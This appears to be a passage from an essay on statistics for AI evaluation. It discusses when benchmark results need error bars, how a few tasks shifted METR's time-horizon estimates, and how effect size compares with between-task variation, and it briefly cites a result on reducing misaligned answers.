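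A second defence is that everyone uses the same public benchmark, so the choice of questions needs no error bar. Wang accepts this when the particular questions are the goal, as with a driving test whose questions are published or a list of important open problems. The defence fails when a paper uses the benchmark as evidence of a general ability, because the questions may not represent that ability, even though giving them to every model makes the comparison fair.

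A few items can determine the result of such a comparison. When METR removed the public tasks from its suite, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7, almost entirely because it lost its high scores on the five RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can matter.

A small sample is easiest to defend when the effect is large. The horizons in version 1.1 rise from 3.5 minutes for an early GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, a factor of about 90, so the direction is clear even if each horizon is uncertain by a factor of two. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The uncertainty in the horizons is still too large to rank two models released a few months apart, at least without pairing. Wang observes that nobody would object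 to a sample of one if a model solved an important open problem, because the chance of success by luck is close to zero. Once models solve some of the problems in a set, comparing their success rates requires the usual error bars.

An effect has to be large compared with the variation between units of the kind the claim is about. Suppose probe A led by 20 points on eight tasks in a single model, and σb were 8, twice the value in the running example. The standard error would be 8.5 points, so the lead would be 2.3 standard errors from zero. A lead of 5 points would be only 0.6 standard errors from zero. In Nadaf's main experiment, removing the persona subspace during training lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero across all 83 prompt clusters, and removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, that result would hold under any reasonable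 choice of unit among the prompts or answers.
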